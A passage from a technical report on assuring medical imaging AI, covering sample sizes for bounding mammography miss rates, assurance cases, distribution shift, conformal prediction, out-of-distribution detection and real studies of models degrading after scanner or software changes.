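Even if the assumption holds, a test on a limited number of women leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the model detects all n cancers in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the cancers are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm:

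(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For an upper bound of 1%, the developer needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. This requires n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.07, so the test needs 299 cancers and no misses. With no misses, the bound is 14% for 20 cancers and 78% for two. Carter and Woolson repeat an earlier statistician's warning that a small diagnostic test with no false negatives can create unreasonable optimism.

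Few models would pass the larger test, because even one with a true miss rate of 0.1% would have a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 299 cancers. In the developer's test, the model missed 20 of 100 cancers, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 28%. The target allows only 25%, so the test does not establish with 95% confidence that the model meets the target, even on scanner A. A model with a sensitivity of exactly 75% would detect 80 or more cancers out of 100 about 15% of the time.

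The requirement grows quickly when a developer wants a bound for each combination of conditions. Four scanners, three software versions, three age bands and four classes of breast density make

4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 cells

and bounding the miss rate at 1% in each cell separately takes 144 × 299 = 43,056 cancers. If 1% of screened women have cancer, the developer would have to collect about 4.3 million examinations, and more if the cancers were unevenly spread across the cells. Each bound would also have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so about seven of the 144 could fail. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the developer could divide the 5% among the cells, which raises the requirement to 793 cancers per cell, or 114,192 in total.

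Other designs need fewer cancers, but each has a limitation. If the three software versions are versions of the model, the developer can run all of them on the same stored images, and 48 × 299 = 14,352 different cancers are enough. This does not work for versions of the scanner's reconstruction software unless the developer has kept the raw measurements. A developer could also bound the miss rate separately for each scanner, version, age band and density class. This takes as few as 1,196 cancers, because each cancer counts towards all four factors, but it could miss a failure that occurs only in very dense breasts on one scanner.

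The smallest test pools all the cells and uses 299 cancers in total. The resulting bound applies only to the average over the tested mix. If a cell contains 2% of the cancers, or about six of the 299, and the model misses half of them, that cell adds only one percentage point to the overall miss rate.

These calculations assume independent cases. If the developer counts three images from each of 100 women, and the model always detects or misses a woman's cancer on all three, the test has 100 independent results, not 300, and the upper bound on the miss rate after no misses is 3%, not 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make conclusions from failure-free tests "extremely optimistic". Their method lets assessors include doubts about independence in the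 calculation.

Test records also need to count false alarms and misses separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. They show that combining the two in one count can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use the records cautiously. The mammography model made 1,010 errors in the developer's test, of which 990 were false alarms. If its misses doubled from 20 to 40, the total would rise only to 1,030. Salako and Muhammad also describe logging each decision with the software version and the operating conditions. For an imaging model, that would mean storing the conditions in R with every result.

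### Errors that get past an input check

Some examinations will fall outside R, and an input check may not stop them all. Let e be an upper bound on the model's error rate inside R, and c the share of outside examinations that the check stops. An error that the hospital accepts must come from inside or outside R, so

P(error and accepted) = P(R) × P(error and accepted | R) + P(not R) × P(error and accepted | not R)

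Inside R, the model cannot make more accepted errors than errors, so that probability is at most e. Outside R, accepted errors cannot outnumber accepted examinations, so the probability is at most 1 − c. Therefore

P(error and accepted) ≤ P(R)e + P(not R)(1 − c)

Consider a hypothetical screening service with a more accurate model than the one in the running example. Of its examinations, 95% fall inside R, the model is wrong on at most 2% of these, and the check stops 80% of the rest. The bound is

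0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.019 + 0.010 = 0.029

In 10,000 examinations, up to 190 errors could come from examinations inside R and another 100 from examinations outside R that pass the check. The bound is on errors as a share of all examinations. If the check passes every examination inside R, the service accepts 9,600 results, and up to 3.0% of those are wrong.

The bound assumes that the model is wrong on every outside examination that gets through. This is usually pessimistic, since even the retinal system was right for just over half of the patients on a scanner it had not been trained on. But the service has no test results for cases outside R, so it has no evidence for a lower figure.

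The figures for e and c also need care. If the check stops none of the outside examinations, the bound rises to 6.9%. A 2% limit on all errors also gives little protection to women with cancer. If 1% of those screened have cancer, a model could miss every cancer, raise a false alarm for another 1% of women and still meet the limit. The service should calculate the bound separately for women with and without cancer, using the miss rate as e for those with cancer. It would then need the sample sizes calculated above.

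### A software change that nobody recorded

During a routine visit, an engineer updates the reconstruction software on scanner A. The images look slightly sharper, and the model's error rate inside R rises from 2% to 10%. R specifies the scanner but not its software version, so every updated examination still falls inside R and passes the check. The bound is now

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.105

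but the service's documents still put it at 0.029. In 10,000 examinations, there could be 1,050 accepted errors, when the documents allow for 290.

The arithmetic was correct both times, but the value of e was out of date, and nothing in R would have led anyone to replace it. The assurance case below would at least give the service a place to record that e might be out of date. Its top claim is that the service accepts a wrong result from the model in no more than 2.9% of examinations. This claim follows by calculation from the first three claims in the table, and the fourth is a side-claim.

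| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Triggers for reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of examinations are inside R | Six months of image files | A mobile unit now uses another scanner | New equipment or a new clinic |
| The error rate inside R is at most 2% | 175 errors in 10,000 test examinations | Some "healthy" women in the test had cancers that appeared later | A new model version or threshold; late diagnoses among the tested women |
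| The check stops at least 80% of outside examinations | It stopped 420 of 500 in a trial | The outside images now arriving differ from those in the trial | An unfamiliar kind of outside image |
| Later examinations inside R resemble the tested ones in everything that affects error | A comparison of equipment, protocols and patients | The scanner's software has changed since the test | A service visit, an update, a new protocol or a jump in the recall rate |

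Each of the first three claims comes from a sample. If the service is 95% confident in each, it can guarantee only 85% confidence that all three are true, and no more than that for the top claim.

Before the engineer's visit, the service log refutes the defeater about scanner software. The visit makes that refutation out of date, but the case looks the same until somebody acts on the trigger and reopens the defeater. The side-claim and the top claim are then unsupported. If the service retests the model and finds 100 errors in 1,000 examinations, that result rebuts the second claim.

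The service could then add the scanner's software version to R. Examinations made with updated software would now count as outside R, though the model itself would be no better. If the image files record the version, the check can stop all of these examinations, and the service has to manage without the model on them until it has new test results. A service that expects to lose the use of the model in this way after every update has some reason not to look for updates.

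Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, explain why such triggers matter. Evidence may reflect an old version of a system or old assumptions about how people use it, and the effect of a change may not be obvious. They propose a method that automatically highlights some of the affected parts of a safety case. Someone still has to notice the change and enter it, and in this example nobody did.

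Measurements from use can also update the figures in an assurance case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) starts with an estimate of how often a safety barrier works and revises it by Bayesian inference as operators record successes and failures. The screening service's input check is such a barrier. Suppose the service gives its initial estimate of 80% the weight of 100 examinations, and the check then stops only 30 of the next 50 examinations outside R. The new estimate of c is (80 + 30) / 150, or 73%, and the bound calculated with it rises from 2.9% to 3.2%. The service can count only the examinations it recognises as outside R, so this method would not have detected the software update either.

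### How much old evidence survives a change

The service might hope to keep some of its old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of reusing either all the old evidence or none of it. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The system is the same, and weather and traffic data give assessors some reason to believe that summer is no more dangerous.

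The assessors state a few beliefs about the failure rate instead of specifying exactly how likely each possible rate is, and the method finds the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results. In the example, they are 80% confident, for each season separately, that the vehicle fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. They are 90% confident that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter. After 200 failure-free scenarios in summer, their confidence that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000 is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that minimum to about 89.9%, the same increase as roughly 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would give.

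This is a reasonable compromise for a hospital that opens a second clinic with the same equipment and similar patients. It is much less suitable for a new scanner or a software update, because it depends on the belief that the new setting is no worse, and even a sharper image can increase the model's errors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself, including software updates, to future work.

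### What images without diagnoses can establish

After the update, the service has plenty of new images but few confirmed diagnoses. Machine-learning researchers would say that it has unlabelled data from the new setting and labelled data from the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

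error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how different the two sets of images are with respect to a given family of models. It is twice the largest difference between the settings in how often any two models from the family disagree. Researchers can estimate it without diagnoses by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the best classifier of the right kind mislabels 45% of the images from each setting, d is 2 × (1 − 0.45 − 0.45) = 0.2. With an old error rate of 2%, the bound is then 0.02 + d/2 + λ = 0.12 + λ.

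λ is the lowest total error, adding the error rates in both settings, that any single model in the family could achieve. It is small if one rule works well both before and after the update. To measure it, the service would need diagnoses for the new images. It can argue that λ is small because cancer is the same disease whichever software made the picture, and this is often plausible, but the argument comes from medical knowledge, not from the images.

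Even with a small λ, the bound is too loose to use as a figure in an assurance case. If a classifier can always distinguish the two settings, ½d is 1 and the bound is useless, even if the difference has no effect on the model. The sampling term can also be large. With 10,000 unlabelled images from each setting, it is about 0.57 even for a very simple family of models, one whose VC dimension (a measure of complexity) is 10. The bound is more useful for explaining why comparing images cannot be enough.

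A better method cannot avoid the need for λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with cases arranged along a line. The old cases are all negative and at odd-numbered positions, while the new cases are all positive and at even-numbered positions. Each model can divide the line at only one point. The divergence is tiny because the old and new cases are spread along the line in almost the same way, but a model that is perfect on the old cases is wrong on nearly all the new ones.

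The example even satisfies covariate shift, a common assumption that a given input has the same chance of each diagnosis in both settings, because no position contains both an old and a new case. The general proof uses the same idea. If the new cases might be all positive or all negative, and the learner gets the same data either way, then any prediction it makes will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. Covariate shift is therefore not enough when combined with only a small divergence or only a small λ, but a small divergence and a small λ together are enough.

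A hospital with a fixed model wants to estimate the model's accuracy, not train a new one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating accuracy is just as hard in general. Accuracy in the new setting can be worked out for every possible classifier only if the assumptions and the data together determine how diagnoses depend on images there.

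The running example shows how much depends on the assumption. The model flagged 10.7% of women in the original test. Suppose it now flags 17%, and the hospital has no diagnoses yet.

| Assumption about what stayed the same | Cancers in 10,000 women | Missed cancers | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's sensitivity and specificity | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0% |
| The cancer rates among flagged and cleared women | About 146 | About 19 | 15.9% |

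The first assumption fits a clinic that has begun to take women with symptoms. The second could fit a clinic that now screens more women of the kind the model often flags. The two rows have the same share of women flagged, so that share cannot be used to tell which assumption is true, but the number of missed cancers differs by a factor of ten.

Within these limits, unlabelled data can be useful. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of old images below it equals the model's error rate on those images. They then estimate the error rate on new images as the share that fall below the same threshold. On a range of standard image and text collections, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. They state that the method must fail for some kinds of shift. A hospital could use such an estimate as a reason to investigate, but it would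 be weak evidence that the model still meets its target.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to each output of a model without requiring knowledge of how the model works. The model returns a set of possible answers, and the method controls how often the set contains the true one. Assurance teams may find this attractive because it seems to replace a claim about the model with a theorem.

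The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses calibration cases that have known answers and were not used in training. For each case, the hospital calculates a score that is high when the model's output fits the true answer poorly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the prediction set for a new woman contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives cancer 0.35 and no cancer 0.65, the set contains both, and the hospital could send her examination to a second radiologist.

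Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, state the guarantee as

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the permitted failure rate, here 10%. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probability of the data. Independent cases from one unchanging source are exchangeable. A woman scanned after the software update is not exchangeable with women scanned before it, if the update changed the images.

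The guarantee is an average over everyone, which is a serious weakness in screening. If 1% of women have cancer, the prediction sets could leave out the true answer for all of them and still be right for 99% of women. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) makes this point about individual diagnoses and adds that the guarantee can also fail when the frequency of each diagnosis changes. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives a similar warning about subgroups.

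The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-imaging methods, recommends this for minorities and unusual diagnoses. For a 99% guarantee among women with cancer, each cell needs at least 99 calibration cancers, or 14,256 for all 144 cells. This is fewer than 299 per cell because the guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With any one set of 99, there is a 37% chance that the true coverage is below 99%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the hospital again needs 299 cancers per cell.

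Barber and colleagues also worked out what remains of the guarantee when exchangeability fails. If each calibration case i has a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, the loss of coverage is at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if the new case swapped places with case i. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and close to 1 if the two orders would be easy to tell apart. If a hospital's images drift gradually, it can keep the loss small by giving recent cases more weight. The result also holds if dᵢ compares only the scores rather than the full images and diagnoses, so a change that doesn't affect the scores doesn't add to the loss.

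This is close to what an assurance case needs, because it turns "the cases are similar enough" into a quantity, but the hospital cannot easily measure it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating this kind of distance impractical and proposes other ways to bound the loss. Barber and colleagues accept that anyone who relies on their bound implicitly assumes the weighted distances are small.

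Another approach, which the brain-imaging review suggests as a response to scanner drift, gives more weight to training images that resemble the new ones. It assumes covariate shift and needs a good estimate of how common each kind of image is in the two settings. In their impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues construct two problems in which a learner would see exactly the same data. Re-weighting the training images reduces the error from 100% to almost nothing in one problem and does the reverse in the other. A hospital would need to know which problem it had before deciding whether to re-weight.

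Coverage can fall sharply when the assumption fails. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease from non-image patient data. On patients from another population, coverage was between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. The paper suggests that an operator who saw such a fall would know immediately that the model was outside its valid domain. But calculating coverage requires the true diagnoses, which in breast screening may not be known for months or years.

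### Can software learn to recognise unsuitable images?

The acceptance bound depends on c, the share of cases outside the validity conditions that the input check stops. This share can be close to 1 for a condition that software can read from the image file, such as the scanner's name. The check has to test other conditions using the image itself. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection and have studied whether a program can learn it using only images that meet the conditions.

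Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some method gets as close as desired to the best possible detector as its training data grow, whatever unsuitable cases turn up. They prove that no method can do this for all possible distributions. One reason is that suitable and unsuitable images can overlap, and no check can always correctly classify an image that could have come from either group. The task can be impossible even without overlap, because the training images do not show what the unsuitable ones will look like.

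Learning becomes possible under stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that it can succeed when unsuitable images differ clearly from suitable ones in both content and style. A chest x-ray sent to the mammography model by mistake would be such a case. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, because they also accept methods whose data requirements vary by problem, with no limit fixed in advance. Such a method exists if some minimum distance separates the two groups of images. The absence of overlap is not sufficient by itself, but a method also exists if the groups do not overlap and one of them is spread smoothly, without sudden jumps in how common similar images are. If the suitable images also lie within a region of limited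 size, the developer can calculate in advance how many are enough.

These are assumptions about images the service has not yet seen. The assumed minimum distance is reasonable for a chest x-ray among mammograms, but hard to defend for images from scanner A before and after an update. The model may score those images differently even when neither a person nor the check can easily tell them apart.

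Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that many common detectors test whether an image's features are far from those in training, or whether the model is uncertain about its answer, rather than whether the image comes from a different source. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. Training a cancer model likewise does not require it to learn features that separate two versions of reconstruction software, even if the difference affects its scores.

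A check that relies on a single measurement can also fail to detect some changes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, for almost any such measurement, the images can change in ways that leave the measurement's distribution exactly the same. The check then flags changed images no more often than unchanged ones. For instance, a check based on average brightness could not detect an update that sharpened edges without changing average brightness. Using several measurements makes such failures less likely but does not rule them out.

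To avoid raising more and more false alarms, some checks reset their own threshold as conditions drift. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, without confirmed answers, these checks need an extra assumption to determine whether a group of unusual scores comes from rare but suitable images or from unsuitable ones.

An image can also be unusual without causing an error. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied two standard tests for distribution shift to tabular prediction tasks affected by COVID-19. Both tests detected a shift in every task, but conformal coverage after the shift ranged from 12% to 100%, so the tests could not identify the tasks in which the coverage guarantee had failed.

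The screening service therefore has evidence about c only for the kinds of outside image it has tested. Stopping 420 of 500 such images is good evidence that c is at least 80% for similar images. The service has no evidence that c is above zero for a software change that was not in the trial, and if R does not mention software, images affected by that change do not count as outside cases.

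## How imaging models perform inside and outside their tested conditions

A real software update affected a breast-screening model in Aberdeen in much the same way as the imaginary update in the screening example. Researchers have also tested imaging models on unfamiliar scanners, removed information from images in the laboratory, looked for models that rely on the wrong cues, and followed models in working clinics. They use these designs to answer different questions, and people who cite the results sometimes confuse them.

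| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test: the model reads stored images with known outcomes | How recall and sensitivity differ between scanners or software versions | What clinicians would have done with the output |
| Silent run: the model reads new images, but nobody acts on its output | Whether an old threshold suits current images | How clinicians would respond, and which cancers will appear later |
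| Laboratory or reader study | That a particular failure can happen, and sometimes why | How often it happens in practice |
| Prospective study: clinicians act on the output | What happens with this model, these scanners and these readers | What would happen elsewhere, or after a change |

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

Mia is a commercial model that gives each screening mammogram a score from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran it on stored images from 55,916 women who attended screening in NHS Grampian, the health service for the Aberdeen area, between 2016 and 2019. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia's manufacturer had calibrated it for several types of machine, including the older Hologic Lorad Selenia, but nobody had evaluated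 it on the Selenia Dimensions. A validity condition that required only a Hologic machine would still have covered every image.

At its preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the main problem was the threshold. The researchers gave the manufacturer 16,204 examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, to work out a new threshold for the site. They kept 45,444 other examinations for testing.

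With the new threshold of 0.2938, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, at a different date on each. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new one.

This is unusually good evidence that the upgrade caused the change. Mia stayed the same throughout, and the staggered dates make it unlikely that another event was responsible. If the mix of women being screened had changed, the human readers' results should have shifted too, but the first reader's changed little, with sensitivity going from 85.4% to 87.9% and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have altered the images in ways that made no obvious difference to human readers.

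The manufacturer then set thresholds of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The table compares the results on the 45,444 test examinations, which included 303 cancers the service had found at screening.

| Reader | Recall rate | Cancers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 (98.3%) | 21,631 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 (91.4%) | 5,619 |
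| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 (86.1%) | 2,185 |

Calibration therefore avoided about 16,000 false alarms, but Mia detected 21 fewer cancers. Its recall rate was still well above the human reader's and above the 9% that UK standards allow for double reading. In double reading, two people read each examination and a third settles disagreements. De Vries and colleagues concluded that Mia would work best combined with human readers.

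With the new thresholds, Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds in women the service had cleared. Flagging 13% of women at random would have caught about 18 of these cancers, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the 47.

The study covers one product at one centre, with a mostly white population. It also provides much less evidence about the new software than about the old. Only about 10,000 of the examinations, with 66 screen-detected cancers, came after the upgrade, and the manufacturer needed 35 extra cancers from one machine to get a stable second threshold. The recall rate after an upgrade is easy to measure on that many examinations, but Mia's sensitivity is hard to measure with so few cancers.

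The image files recorded the software version, so an assurance case could have included an input check that held back every image from version 1.8. But before this study, a hospital had little reason to add that condition, because its own radiologists had noticed nothing wrong.

In the Aberdeen test, Mia read stored images, and no women were recalled because of its output. *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service* likewise describes the work as a test on anonymised past data. A case study in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, matches the test in its details but presents it as an incident in live use. It says that a site had implemented the tool and that, after a routine upgrade, the clinical team saw its recall rate triple to nearly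 50% of examinations.

The College has also merged two findings. The nearly 50% figure comes from the preset threshold across the whole period, most of which was before any upgrade. The tripling happened at the first site-specific threshold, where monthly recall never exceeded 38.6%. The College's advice to revalidate after an upgrade is still sound. But its account suggests that clinical staff would notice such a change, and the study gives no evidence of that. Data scientists found the jump afterwards by plotting the results.

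### Other scanners and a different kind of failure

A second model's results also differed between the same two Hologic machines. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on past examinations of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. Its performance was similar on machines from Hologic, Siemens and GE, but among the Hologic machines it recalled 6.3% of women screened on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those screened on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Different women were screened on each machine, so the comparison is less clean than the one in Aberdeen, but it suggests that the problem was not limited to Mia.

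Kelly and colleagues then ran the model silently on 9,266 new examinations at 12 London sites, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. After two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team made the thresholds stricter, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and new data.

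The researchers attributed the mismatch to newer machines, changes in the mix of patients, and human readers who had become more cautious about recalling women. A silent run cannot separate these causes as well as the staggered upgrades in Aberdeen did, but it catches the problem before any woman receives an unnecessary recall letter.

In these examples the model raised too many alarms, but *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that raised too few. The researchers ran a commercial model, ProFound AI, on 22,673 past examinations from six sites in a Swiss screening programme and flagged every examination that scored 23 or more out of 100. The table gives the results for each type of machine, counting cancers found at screening or within the following year.

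| Machine | Share of examinations flagged | Cancers flagged, shared threshold | Cancers flagged, machine's own threshold | Cancers found by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 65 of 74 | 62 of 74 |
| GE | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 27 of 35 | 33 of 35 |

Among women whose cancer radiologists had found, the median score was 28 on the Philips machines and about 75 on the other two. An executive of the company that makes the model said its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A hospital that expected problems to show up as a surge in recalls would have found the Philips figures reassuring, because a low number of flagged examinations looks like good specificity if no one counts the missed cancers.

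Blum and colleagues conclude that the model performed poorly on the Philips machines even with a separate threshold, and that hospitals may need to withdraw it from some machines. The first conclusion needs qualifying because they chose each threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which treats missing 5% of cancers as no worse than falsely flagging 5% of women without cancer. The resulting threshold for the Philips machines flagged only 8.4% of women, with a specificity of 92.0%. A lower threshold would have caught more cancers but raised more false alarms, which a screening programme might well accept.

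However, the researchers set and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, which tends to overstate performance. Also, 35 cancers are too few for a firm conclusion in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the Philips machines runs from 59.9% to 89.6%.

Moving a threshold helps only while the model still ranks patients reasonably well. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (2026) compared five network designs on mammograms from four countries. On images from outside the models' training population, AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3, and sensitivity at 95% specificity fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. These were research models, so the drop may be a different size for a commercial product like Mia. But a hospital whose model has lost that much AUC needs to have it retrained or stop using it, because changing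 the threshold can't restore the lost ranking.

An assurance case should therefore state, for each validity condition, whether the model needs recalibration or should not be used when that condition fails. The retinal system failed on an unfamiliar scanner and was unsuitable for use with it until its developers retrained the system.

### Images that look better than they are

Learned software increasingly produces medical images as well as reading them. It can turn a faster or lower-dose scan into a smooth, sharp image. This helps patients and hospitals, but it also makes image quality a less reliable guide to how much the scanner measured.

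*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a brain image from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data. The researchers, most of whom work at the FDA's device centre, added a simulated lesion to the image. They then reconstructed the image from reduced data, simulating scans four or eight times faster than normal, using both a conventional method and a neural network.

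When the scan is sped up fourfold, the lesion is visible in both the conventional image and the network's image. At eightfold, it is missing from both because the faster scan lost the information needed to show it. The conventional image is obviously poor, so a radiologist would distrust it, but the network's image looks good enough for a diagnosis and gives no visible sign that something is missing.

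Root mean squared error, a standard numerical check, also gives the wrong answer here. It measures the average pixel-by-pixel difference between a reconstruction and the original, and a small lesion contributes very little to it. By this measure, the network's picture without the lesion was better than the conventional four-fold picture with it.

This is one image with one artificial lesion, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Delfino and colleagues also describe a CT study of real patients by Jensen and colleagues. Three readers looked for cancer that had spread to the liver, using standard-dose CT with conventional reconstruction and reduced-dose CT with learned reconstruction.

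| Measure | Standard dose, conventional method | Reduced dose, learned method |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions found | 159 of 161 (98.8%) | 136 of 161 (84.5%) |
| Readers' average rating of image quality | 3.4 out of 5 | 3.6 out of 5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio in the lesions | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The readers preferred the images on which they found fewer lesions. Jensen and colleagues changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so it is unclear from this comparison which change was responsible. Separating the two effects would have required scans at the standard dose with the learned method and at the reduced dose with the conventional one. The result still casts doubt on the claim a hospital is most likely to make, that learned reconstruction allows a lower dose without losing lesions, because the hospital would also be changing both at once.

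Learned reconstruction can also add false features to an image. Delfino and colleagues mention a 30-year-old man whose hip MRI, reconstructed by a neural network, appeared to show cartilage damage that he did not have. They argue that more training data or a different network design cannot eliminate such errors, because a network fills gaps with what was typical of its training images and has no further information about the patient.

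These results suggest that measuring the image is not enough to define validity conditions. An input check on noise or sharpness would have rated the worse CT images higher, and neither a diagnostic model nor a radiologist can find a lesion that is missing from the reconstruction. The conditions therefore need to cover how the image was produced, including the dose, scan speed and reconstruction method, and require that this combination has been tested on the intended clinical task.

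### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

A model can also fail because it learned a shortcut instead of learning the disease properly. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the diagnosis in the training images but is not part of the disease, such as the priority of the x-ray order in the hip-fracture example.

In the best-known early study, published in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia on chest x-rays. About a third of the x-rays from a New York hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from a national research collection. A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.815 on images from a third source. The networks could also identify the source of an x-ray almost every time. Because pneumonia was far more common in one source than the other, a network could improve its predictions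 by recognising the source.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported in 2021 that models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest x-rays relied partly on text markers at the edges of the images and on how patients were positioned. The developers had often taken the positive and negative images from different collections. The models did much worse at other hospitals.

A hidden subgroup is a set of patients for whom a model does badly but whom nobody has labelled as a group. In 2020, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without one. The overall AUC did not show that the model was weaker on untreated patients, who had the most to gain from it.

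Those were research models, mostly trained on public collections, and recent products may be better. Kelly and colleagues' results are the strongest counter-evidence. Google deliberately trained its model on data from a broad range of countries, sites, manufacturers and scanning protocols. When the researchers compared the model with the first human reader in the NHS data, they found no systematic differences by age, deprivation, ethnicity or breast density.

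In two groups, the model failed a test of whether its sensitivity was within five percentage points of the human reader's, but this was due more to the groups' small size than to the model. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas, the model's estimated sensitivity was seven points higher than the reader's, but there were so few cancers that the true difference could have been anywhere from ten points worse to 24 points better. The other group, women of mixed ethnicity, had only 21 cancers.

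The researchers estimate that settling the question would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. They also acknowledge that they left out women who had no later screening result to confirm they were free of cancer. This may have removed some of the women the health service already reaches least well.

An audit of this kind can examine only groups that appear in the records. Comparing ages or ethnic groups would not have revealed the chest-drain problem. In Kelly and colleagues' data, one of the clearest differences in recall was between two models of mammography machine. A search for subgroups should therefore cover equipment and procedures as well as patients. If it finds a group on which the model performs poorly, the assurance case should list that group as a defeater with a named trigger rather than include it only in an average.

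### Trials inside stated conditions

Models can perform very well with suitable machines and readers. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by a model called Transpara. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara scored each examination, and the programme sent those with low or intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. The model also supported the radiologists' decisions.

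In the interim analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists using the model found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance and that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 and a 44% cut in reading workload.

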